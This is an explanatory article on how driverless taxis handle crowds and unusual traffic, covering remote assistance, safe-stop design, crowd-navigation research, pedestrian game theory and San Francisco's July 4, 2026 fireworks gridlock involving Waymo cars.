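# Remote human assistance for driverless cars in crowds and unusual traffic

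## How a driverless taxi handles what it does not understand

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that passengers hail through an app and that carries them with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, calls its system the Waymo Driver. When the system encounters something it cannot interpret, it can send a request for advice to a person in a distant office. Remote help is especially hard to provide in dense crowds, blackouts, emergency scenes and streets under police control, because people there often don't follow the ordinary rules of the road and many cars may need help at the same time.

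SAE International, the engineering society whose terms the industry uses, classes driverless taxis as Level 4, which means they drive without human supervision but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car, which would drive under all conditions, does not yet exist.

### Who runs them, and how many

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. A month earlier, Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a fleet of about 4,000 and a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not publish figures by city. In September, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 300 in Austin and only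 dozens in Denver, where public service had just begun.

In October Waymo said it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Well over half of them are in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so a Waymo that stops in the wrong place will often have nobody inside for a police officer to talk to.

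Tesla runs cars with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver. On December 4, 2026, the Texas register listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, more than Waymo had there in November, though not all registered cars are necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla's cars had driven about 3.3 million miles without supervision by October, far fewer than the 271.3 million miles Waymo counted without a human driver through June.

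Amazon's Zoox is smaller. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. It added an airport service there in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). It also offers free rides in San Francisco (TechSpot, 2026, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*) and has brought its vehicles to Atlanta, where public rides have not yet started (CBS News, 2026, *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*). Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run comparable services in China. The Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel or driver's seat. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which makes up most of the company's Texas registrations, has no manual controls either. If one of these vehicles stalls, nobody can climb in and drive it out of the way.

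### From sensors to steering

Driverless car software traditionally works in stages. Perception identifies the objects around the car using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), though Tesla uses only cameras. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning computes a path that avoids them and obeys traffic law, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of driverless cars that stop where they should not, explains that engineers attach measures of confidence to detection, forecasting and planning. If a delivery van is standing in the lane with its hazard lights on, perception may identify it with near certainty, while prediction gives little confidence about whether it will leave in five seconds or twenty minutes. The planner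 then has to choose between waiting and crossing the center line. Some newer systems replace the stages with one large model that runs from sensor data to motion, but this does not make it easier to predict when the van will leave.

Every Level 4 system also has an operational design domain, which SAE's standard J3016 defines as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of "certain traffic or roadway characteristics" (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026).

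The company that runs the fleet can shrink the domain when something goes wrong. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a recall letter from the federal vehicle-safety regulator, covers one such fault in up to 3,791 Waymo vehicles. Waymo responded by adding weather limits and updating its maps. Rivers reports that Waymo removed freeways from the domain altogether in November, after its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes.

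When the car leaves its domain or an important part fails, J3016 calls for a fallback that should end in a minimal risk condition. The standard describes this as "a stable, stopped condition" meant "to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". It allows the car to operate briefly outside its domain if the surroundings change suddenly, for instance when something obscures the lane lines.

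These rules give limited guidance on crowds. An operator can easily list streets, hours and weather in advance, but a street that is empty in the morning can be full of people leaving a fireworks show later that day. The operator could include crowd density in the domain, but the car would have to measure it, and might already be among the people by the time it had a good measurement.

A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map that changes what a car may do inside it. The most familiar example is the edge of a service area. Herger relays estimates that Waymo's service area covers more than 860 square kilometers around San Francisco and more than 390 in Austin. An operator can also draw a small geofence around a few blocks for one evening. The car doesn't need to understand what is happening inside, but someone has to know about the event and enter it. The US Department of Transportation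 already runs a scheme for publishing road works in machine-readable form, but Tandon and colleagues describe its coverage as limited because it depends on local authorities taking part.

### What an unsure car can do

When a driverless taxi cannot interpret a situation, it has several possible responses, and stopping is the last of them. The mildest is to continue slowly. Lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time, which is often enough for a plastic bag or a half-hidden cyclist. This works badly on a road that is filling up, because a car that creeps forward may get boxed in. Rerouting avoids this problem, but only if there is still a junction between the car and the obstacle. Past that point, the car can wait. Waiting does little harm behind a van that is about to leave, but in front of a fire station it can seriously delay fire engines.

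The car can also request advice from a remote human. It may be stopped in a live traffic lane while it waits, so the value of the advice depends partly on how quickly it arrives.

Pulling over to the curb, probably what most people picture as a safe stop, requires free curb space and a car that can still perceive and steer well enough to reach it. It can also be the wrong choice. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had just struck. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car moved toward the side of the road instead of staying where it was, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's license to operate, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars.

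That leaves stopping in the lane, which needs no curb, no route and hardly any perception. Brettin and colleagues point out that the J3016 standard gives an in-lane stop as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from achieving a minimal risk condition. The distinction hardly matters to a bus driver stuck behind the car, and writers on the subject often blur it. Tandon and colleagues, for example, discuss curbside and in-lane stops together as minimal risk behavior.

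### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

The term "remote operation" covers two different activities. Under J3016's definition of remote assistance, a distant human gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" to help it continue its trip when the automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Under its definition of remote driving, a remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, such as braking, steering, accelerating or shifting gear.

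With remote assistance, the car still drives itself. A remote assistant might use a mouse to place a few waypoints on a screen, and the onboard system then steers and brakes to follow them. A remote driver controls the car directly, typically from a desk with a wheel and pedals, and the car need not have an automated driving system. The term "event-driven" in the definition means that a remote assistant helps with a particular difficulty and need not watch any one car continuously.

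Operators use remote help when the automation cannot handle a situation, and Brettin and colleagues see a gap in the safety argument for these cases. In their example, a car cannot get through a construction site by itself and calls for a person, who guides it between the barriers. Halfway through, the connection degrades and the person can no longer control the car properly. The automated driving system is now outside the conditions it was designed for, so nobody can be sure that its own fallback will work. Simply braking is not reliably safe. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged the result unsafe, based on their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

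One proposal would allow remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the vehicle to an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. Losing the connection seems a more pressing worry for remote driving, because it leaves nobody at the controls. A car under remote assistance still perceives the road and can brake by itself, but it does so in a place where its perception has already fallen short once.

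### When a safe stop blocks the street

A car that has stopped on the road and cannot continue without a person's intervention is an immobilization. Tandon and colleagues' main argument is that in complex and time-critical settings, "stopping is not equivalent to safety". The minimal risk condition assumes that less motion means less risk, which is sensible when a sensor fails on a quiet road. It also assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, which is not true on a narrow street, on a streetcar line or at an emergency scene where seconds matter. Stopping lowers the chance that the car will hit something, but it does not help the people behind it and may leave a police officer or firefighter to move the car. In their most recent case, from March 2026, a stopped Waymo in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

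To support this, they collected 11 entries from news reports, public hearings and official filings, and sorted them by which part of the driving pipeline seemed to have failed.

| Stage at fault | Entries | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | 1 | Several cars pulled over in an Austin storm and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp |
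| Control | 2 | A car without headlights moved off during a police stop; about ten robotaxis halted together in the lanes of San Francisco's North Beach |
| Perception and planning | 2 | A delivery robot blocked a fire truck; a stopped car obstructed the Austin ambulance |
| Perception and control | 2 | A car drove away from police officers; the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian |
| Control and planning | 3 | Cars stopped suddenly in traffic; a car blocked emergency vehicles; robotaxis repeatedly stopped in front of buses and streetcars |

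The classification deserves less weight than the cases themselves. Five of the 11 entries come from a single California legislative hearing in April 2024, one concerns a delivery robot rather than a car, and others combine a series of stops. Several are not stopping failures. The researchers treat the Cruise case as a harmful sudden stop, although the dragging happened because the car drove on. The labels are also debatable. North Beach is labelled a control failure, but the suggested improvement, that disabled cars should pull over to a safe area before stopping, seems at least as much a matter of planning. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that incident reporting is inconsistent. The table therefore cannot show which failure is most common, but it does show that a stop can cause serious trouble without a collision.

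It is also unclear how much stopping is too much. A car that stopped less readily would block fewer streets but presumably have more collisions, and nobody in this literature has measured the two harms on one scale. Tandon and colleagues want to keep the safe stop and add ways for people to influence what the car does next, through gestures and speech at the scene or guidance from a distance.

The evidence on crashes favors Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the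 sample was small. Electrek gives the underlying rates as 4.06 crashes per million miles for people and 1.28 for Waymo. The study covers less than a fifth of the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2026, and it doesn't count cars that block a street without hitting anything. Axios (2026), which discussed the results alongside San Francisco's recent traffic problems, called crash rates "only one measure" of whether the cars are ready to operate at scale.

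## Why dense crowds stop driverless cars

A driverless taxi must avoid hitting people, which can keep it from moving in a dense crowd. Its planner may find every path ahead blocked. People who expect it to give way have little reason to let it through. Once it stops, the vehicles behind it are stuck too. These problems often occur together but have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another.

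### When every path looks blocked

Robotics researchers encountered the planning problem years before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops, even though a usable path usually exists.

A planner may predict each pedestrian's path separately by extending the person's recent movement, perhaps assuming a constant speed and direction. The prediction is fairly accurate half a second ahead but much less so five seconds ahead, so the further ahead the planner looks, the larger the patch of street it has to treat as possibly occupied. Three pedestrians still leave room between the patches, but with thirty, the patches may overlap and cover the road from curb to curb. Every route then carries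 too high a predicted risk of collision, so the car stays where it is.

Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction, which much of the early research pursued, cannot be enough. Even a planner that knew exactly where everyone was going to walk would have to look for the robot path with the lowest total of length and penalties for colliding with those known trajectories. Each additional person takes up more of the same area, so the lowest achievable total rises with the size of the crowd until no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty about where people will walk makes this worse. In one of his examples, a group of people walks shoulder to shoulder toward the robot. They would probably move apart in practice, but a forecast that leaves out their reaction to the robot contains no gap. The argument assumes that people fill the space. They could happen to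 leave a lane open, but Trautman thinks this unlikely in a dense crowd.

The mistake, in his view, is to treat people's movements as independent of the robot's. He therefore forecasts all the paths together:

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · ∏ p(f_i | z_i)

Here f_R is the robot's path, f stands for the paths of all the people, and z for the observations so far. The product on the right multiplies the separate forecasts for everyone, including the robot, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new term, ψ, lowers the probability of any combination of paths that brings two parties too close together. For each pair at each moment, it contributes a factor of 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes one step along its own part of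 it, observes again and recalculates. The model thus assumes that people and the robot will make some room for each other. If a pedestrian refuses to, the new observations soon outweigh that assumption and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will always make way for the robot, because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot, which was shaped roughly like a human torso and wore a sun hat so people would notice it, had to travel six meters through whoever was there. The researchers completed 488 runs in about three months. A tester walked nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The researchers counted those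 runs as unsafe.

The planner that predicted people separately had unsafe runs 63% of the time. It was cautious and often tried to creep along the walls, where it lacked the precision to avoid collisions. Adding the cooperation model reduced unsafe runs to 28%, and adding people's likely destinations, such as the pizza counter, reduced them to 19%. A simpler planner, which seems closest to a cautious driverless taxi, drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was always safe but stopped moving forward altogether above 0.55 people per square meter.

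Six people also drove the robot by remote control, and they did better than the software at every crowd density. This result may not apply to remote assistance, because the drivers could stand where they could see the robot directly, and they controlled its movements themselves. A remote assistant can do neither, and the car makes a suggested movement only if its software classifies it as safe.

Other features of the trial limit how far its results apply to streets. The robot was slow and, unlike a car, could turn on the spot. On a density scale where 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, all the autonomous planners consistently failed above 0.8. The crowds that matter most for a robotaxi may well be that dense.

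Later work reduced freezing further, at least for small robots. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts the area where a robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. Freezing fell by more than 80% in difficult indoor tests. A car is less able to do this because it has to stay on the road and is much wider than the gaps between people.

### People who know the car will yield

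A planner that models cooperation depends on people cooperating. In 2016, Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental-studies scholar then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave a reason they might not. He compared crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* summarizes his reasoning. Pedestrians know that drivers rarely want to hit them, but a driver may be drunk or distracted, so stepping out carries a small risk of injury or death. A car that reliably obeys the law and avoids risk removes most of that danger.

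The payoffs in this table are illustrative and are measured in seconds of lost time. Either side loses 10 seconds by waiting, and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −10 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, 0 | −10, −10 |

A pedestrian should wait if the car is going to drive on and step out if it is going to yield, but can't be sure which a human driver will do. If being hit counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds and waiting as a loss of 10, stepping out is better only when the chance that the driver fails to stop is below one in 100,000. Few drivers are that dependable. If a car always yields, that chance is zero and stepping out is always better. The car loses 10 seconds to each pedestrian, and in a steady stream of pedestrians it never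 gets to move. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reports that when Millard-Ball substituted a self-driving car in his own model, the pedestrian likewise asserted the right to cross, and won. He thought a ride in such a car would resemble "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, treat this as another form of the freezing robot problem. Better forecasts would not help much with this form, because if people have learned to push in front of the car, an accurate model of their behavior will predict that they do so.

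It is less certain that they do learn this. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes two online surveys that fit the theory. In one, 493 Australians reported a stronger intention to cross in front of driverless vehicles than in front of human drivers in risky situations. In the other, of 589 people in China, those who trusted driverless vehicles more were more willing to cross.

Researchers observing real encounters, however, have seen pedestrians give way to driverless shuttles. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, watched 330 encounters with driverless shuttle pods in a London space shared by vehicles and pedestrians. Some pedestrians started boldly but became less bold as they crossed, and those who met a pod along its path mostly yielded to it. Hulse concluded that people were not taking undue risks and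 seemed somewhat uncertain and uncomfortable. Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz also described pedestrians, alone and in groups, stepping aside to let a self-driving shuttle pass, based on video from a trial.

These observations are evidence against the idea that people immediately exploit a cautious vehicle. They are weaker evidence about San Francisco in 2026, where many residents have had years to learn how the cars behave. People may be polite to a shuttle on trial because it is a novelty. The surveys may instead overstate how readily people would exploit the cars, since it is easy to tell a researcher that one would step in front of a car.

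Millard-Ball's premise that the cars always yield is not quite true either. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reported that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had been deliberately making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, said that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. This assertiveness probably helps at an ordinary crosswalk, where the car can take its turn sooner, but it is much less useful when the next person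 is already in front of the car.

### Planners that negotiate

Some researchers want to build the game of chicken into the car's planning software. In the Sequential Chicken model, developed by Fox, Camara and others, a car and a pedestrian approach the same spot in a series of short turns. At each turn both choose to go fast or slow, and the closer they get, the more likely each becomes to slow down. There is always a small chance that the car won't slow down, and this gives it a credible threat because the pedestrian can't rely on it to give way. Camara and Fox suggest that the threat need not involve a collision, because a vehicle that comes uncomfortably close already imposes a small penalty on the pedestrian.

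In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the model on a real driverless vehicle, which they describe as a first. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of it 20 times. When their paths were likely to conflict, the software chose between full and half speed every half second. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle 43%. A vehicle that always yielded would presumably have won far fewer, but the experiment didn't test one.

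The conditions were unusually safe. The vehicle moved at 0.2 meters per second, participants had to place one foot on every floor tile so that they moved slowly too, and a researcher on board could cut the power. The model fitted people's behavior best if they considered a collision no worse than a three-second delay. Soni and Fox attribute this partly to trust in the researcher's cutoff and partly to people wanting to avoid near misses as well as crashes. The researcher had to make an emergency stop in three crossings. Those participants later said they had been deliberately testing the researcher and would have been less aggressive without that protection. The sample is tiny, but this is the behavior Millard-Ball predicted toward a vehicle that is sure to stop.

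The controller assumes at most one pedestrian, which is its main limitation for crowds. The 2026 result therefore shows that a real vehicle can negotiate with one person at very low speed, which is far short of getting a taxi through a crowd of several hundred. The cafeteria trial, though more than a decade older, is still the more relevant test of density. It is also unclear whether a regulator would accept a taxi whose software deliberately keeps a small chance of not yielding to a pedestrian.

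### How long the car waits

A car that neither negotiates nor edges forward has to wait for a gap. The wait depends on how many people are crossing and how long a gap the car needs, and both have surprisingly large effects.

Suppose people cross independently at an average rate of q per second, and the car needs T seconds without anyone in front of it. The chance that any particular gap lasts at least T seconds is e^(−qT). On average the car must therefore sit through e^(qT) − 1 gaps that are too short. Multiplying this by the average length of a short gap, which is 1/q − T/(e^(qT) − 1), gives the mean wait:

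W = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

| People crossing per second | Mean wait if the car needs 4 seconds | Mean wait if it needs 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 9 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 | 50 seconds | 6.6 minutes |
| 1.5 | 4.4 minutes | 90 minutes |

If a car needs a six-second gap, a tenfold increase in pedestrians, from one every ten seconds to one every second, makes its average wait about 180 times longer. At the higher rate, only about one gap in 400 is long enough. Roughly one car in seven would wait more than twice the average. The table also shows that a more assertive car, which accepts a four-second gap, would wait an average of 50 seconds at the higher rate, but its safety margin would be smaller.

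The formula assumes that people arrive at random and at a steady rate, that nobody yields to the car, and that the car recognizes a sufficient gap the moment it opens. With real crowds, the wait can be shorter or longer. People often cross in groups, which leaves longer gaps between them. If people crossed at the same average rate of one per second but in tight groups of five, the mean wait for a six-second gap would fall from 6.6 minutes to under six seconds. Traffic signals also create gaps if people obey them. On the other hand, people leaving an event may walk along the road or stand in it, and then the car can't simply wait for a gap between people crossing. A stationary car may also lead more people to cross, because those who would have hesitated in front of a moving one now go ahead.

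Courtesy has perhaps the largest effect. If one pedestrian in a hundred stopped to let the car through, and those behind did the same, the mean wait at one person per second would fall to about 80 seconds. Human drivers routinely rely on this courtesy by inching forward and making eye contact, and they rarely need a clear six-second gap. A driverless car can inch forward too, but it has no driver to make eye contact with pedestrians.

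The delay then spreads to the traffic behind. If a vehicle joins the line every ten seconds, a wait of 6.6 minutes leaves about 40 vehicles behind the first. At seven meters each, they occupy about 280 meters, which on many city streets is enough to block at least one junction and delay traffic that was not heading toward the crowd. If every car has to find its own six-second gap, only about nine cars an hour get through in that lane. Human drivers would probably do better by following closely behind the first car to get moving. Several cars from one fleet are more likely to hesitate at the same place because they run the same software.

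The robotaxis in North Beach, one of the cases Tandon and colleagues include, halted together on narrow streets where other traffic had little room to pass. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie described a larger stoppage after the fireworks of July 4, 2026, when driverless cars stuck in travel lanes blocked key streets (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

A remote assistant can help most before the line forms. Once a car is boxed in, the assistant has no other street to suggest and can't make the crowd thin out any faster.

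### When the crowd is hostile

People who mean harm can easily exploit a car that stops for anyone in its way. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a car to keep it from moving while they harassed the passenger and asked for her phone number. In terms of the crossing game, the men had no reason to fear that the car would drive on.

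On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo. People smashed its windows, and someone threw in a firework that set the car on fire. By then a remote assistant could have done little to save it. Any path drawn on the screen would have led through people, as would steering the car directly. The assistant could have called the police and the fire department. Waymo employees can also speak to people outside a car, as Bindley reports they did when police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. But a voice from a speaker seems unlikely to stop people who are already breaking windows. The better opportunity came earlier, when the car could still have avoided the crowded street. The date of the holiday was known in advance.

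During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several Waymos downtown. A remote assistant had much the same options for a surrounded car as in Chinatown, but a fleet-wide decision to stop sending cars into the area and bring out those that could still leave could help the others. The operator has to make that decision, since an assistant answering one car's request may not know that a second car is heading for the same street. Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown Los Angeles and suspended service there only after some had burned. Operators also get less warning of a protest than of a street festival, because a protest can form and move within an hour.

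Remote help might have made more difference in May 2026, when two people attacked an immobilized Waymo late one night in San Francisco's Marina district. A rider, Sherman Watson, was in the front passenger seat. According to Barmann, the attack lasted about ten minutes and shattered the windshield. Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger.

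The car faced two attackers rather than a crowd, so there may have been clear road behind it or to one side. A human driver would very likely have tried to get away. For a remote assistant to do the same, the customer-service agent would first have had to pass the call on quickly, since the person who talks to riders may not be the one who advises the car. The assistant would then have needed a clear view all around the car and the authority to order a retreat, and the car would have had to accept the instruction with people standing right next to it.

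The last requirement is the difficult one, because a car that is allowed to move while someone is touching it could injure a person who is only leaning on the hood or trying to get a friend out. An operator could limit such moves to a slow retreat over road that the cameras show is empty, and require a remote assistant to confirm the attack first. This might have helped Watson if the road behind him was clear. It would not have helped in Chinatown, where people stood on all sides of the car.

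## San Francisco's fireworks gridlock of 4 July 2026

On the evening of July 4, 2026, San Francisco launched fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge for the country's 250th anniversary, and more than 100,000 people went to the northern waterfront to watch. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic around the show. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, and shuttle buses full of people heading home got stuck too. The city had announced the show 19 days earlier, and Mayor Lurie later wrote that Waymo's cars had obstructed traffic despite coordination beforehand.

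### What the city announced

San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie To Light Up Golden Gate Bridge* (2026) set the start of the fireworks for about 9:30 p.m. and recommended watching from Crissy Field, Marina Green or the area around Pier 39. UnderscoreSF (2026) dates the announcement to June 15. The city usually launches its fireworks from a barge near Treasure Island, and people watch from the Embarcadero, close to downtown. The bridge is at the northwestern corner of the city, beside the Presidio, a park with few ways in and out.

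According to the announcement, the parking lots at Crissy Field and Marina Green would be closed all day, and the bridge would close to traffic from about 8:30 p.m. until shortly after the show. Other restrictions were less specific. Some streets might be open only to local traffic at peak times, and drivers were to follow the California Highway Patrol's instructions as traffic control points came into use. An operator could add the bridge closure to its cars' maps weeks ahead, but not a restriction that an officer would decide on that evening.

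The Presidio Trust, the federal agency that manages most of the park, published its own guide on June 15 and updated it on July 2. The guide, *Fourth of July Fireworks on the Golden Gate Bridge* (2026), listed the closures of Halleck Street, which connects Crissy Field to the Main Post at the center of the park, and of Owen Street on the Main Post. It also placed the official ride-hailing zones on the Main Post, so there was good reason for a Waymo carrying someone to the show to drive into the middle of the Presidio, even with a perfect map. The guide warned visitors, however, that a more distant pickup point might be quicker, particularly after the fireworks.

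The city wanted people to leave their own cars at home. Lurie had recommended ride-hailing, along with public transit, walking and cycling, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026).

### How the evening went

Before the fireworks began, shuttle buses from downtown bogged down on their way to the Marina, the neighborhood east of the Presidio. About 45 minutes before the show, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's Muni buses, told people to find another way there, according to *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing* (Barmann, 2026). Lurie wrote that Waymos were already struggling with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians before the show, and that by the end they were stuck in travel lanes. Waymo did not say when its first car got stuck.

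Most of the reports come from the Presidio. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a long line of stalled Waymos blocking Edie Road, which leads to the roundabout on Girard Road. KQED published a photograph of more Waymos in a parking area. According to the caption, over 30 got stuck there and blocked parking for hours. KQED also describes this as the only parking area for the show, which seems doubtful, since the mayor's office had told drivers to expect several Presidio lots to fill up. Jermaine Ellis, who filmed the traffic, estimated about 20 stuck Waymos in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some of these may be the same cars, so the counts cannot be added together. Waymo referred to "several" vehicles and declined to give KQED a number.

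Dave Guingona, who spent two hours in Presidio traffic, told NBC News that people got out of their cars to yell at driverless Waymos (quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*). *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that others were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours. Drivers near the Marina told KTVU that traffic was still at a standstill after 1:30 a.m. (*Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*). Police confirmed that at least one driverless car was blocking traffic.

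Muni's shuttles used the same streets, and an SFMTA official told the agency's board that 30-minute rides had taken closer to an hour and a half, Local News Matters reported. One visitor described a line for the free shuttle three people wide and 0.7 miles long. Stella Lochman, a San Francisco resident, boarded a regular bus near Fort Mason late that night, and 45 minutes later it had traveled less than a block. She blamed drivers who broke traffic rules while nobody was there to direct them.

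According to Waymo, many of its cars drove away once the congestion cleared, but others had run out of charge while idling and needed a tow.

Two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that night, in other parts of the city. Rose Peterson filmed from inside one as it turned left through an intersection where a large firework was burning. A second video shows the car tipping over the firework, which then shot projectiles toward cars, homes and people on the sidewalk. Gazetteer SF reported that this happened in North Beach, while KTVU reported that it happened on the 200 block of Taylor Street. The other car, which was empty, caught fire in Potrero Hill. Nobody reported an injury in either incident.

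These incidents had little to do with the gridlock, and closing the Presidio to driverless cars would not have prevented them. They show a limit of remote assistance, since the software in Peterson's car apparently did not detect a problem that required help. Waymo did not say in its statements whether either car had contacted a remote assistant.

### Causes, and the evidence for each

Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things that led to a bad night". That seems right, although the evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

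The evidence points most strongly to ordinary congestion and a failed transport plan. The SFMTA apologized two days later. Its streets director, Viktoriya Wise, said the system "simply could not handle the volume of people", and the agency counted 41,000 additional riders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026). Wise also said transit is weaker in that part of the city than downtown. The agency had planned dedicated bus lanes on Chestnut Street, but KTVU reports that the plan fell through. An emergency also blocked the bus lane on Van Ness Avenue for part of the evening. A cyclist who rode from Fort Mason to the Civic Center saw no traffic control, although the mayor's office had promised police and SFMTA staff to manage traffic.

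The SFMTA's advice may have made matters worse. In a post that night, it suggested taxis and ride-hailing as alternatives to its delayed buses, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. This would have brought more cars, with or without drivers, onto streets that had no room for them. Christopher Kucera went further in an opinion piece titled *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit*. The evening would very likely have gone badly even with no Waymos on the road.

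Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. UnderscoreSF relays a claim from the news site SFGate that the closures had apparently "missed" Waymo even though the city had announced many of them weeks earlier. This is weak, second-hand evidence that the cars' maps lacked closures they should have had. Both accounts could be true, because the city published some closures and left other restrictions to officers on the spot. The SFMTA had put maps of the planned closures on its *Special Event Service* page. Waymo made an avoidable mistake if its cars' maps lacked those closures, but the city was partly at fault if police closed a street at 9 p.m. without telling the company. Settling this would require comparing the cars' maps with a log of actual closures, and neither Waymo nor the city released such a comparison in July.

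Pedestrians' contribution to the gridlock is less clear. Lurie's letter mentions them, but witnesses mostly described long lines of cars, and few said what the first car in a line was waiting for. It may have been people crossing, a closed street or another car.

Once the first Waymo stopped, those behind it may have made the gridlock worse. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, had warned about this in March, when Waymo appeared before the supervisors. He said the cars travel in long lines, and when the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". A human driver stuck behind a stalled car will often turn around or squeeze past, but Peterson described one stretch of road with a row of Waymos and no other cars, so no human drivers were there to try this.

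Many people in the area also lost cell phone service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Koopman was explaining what can go wrong. Both problems are plausible, but nobody has shown that either occurred that night.

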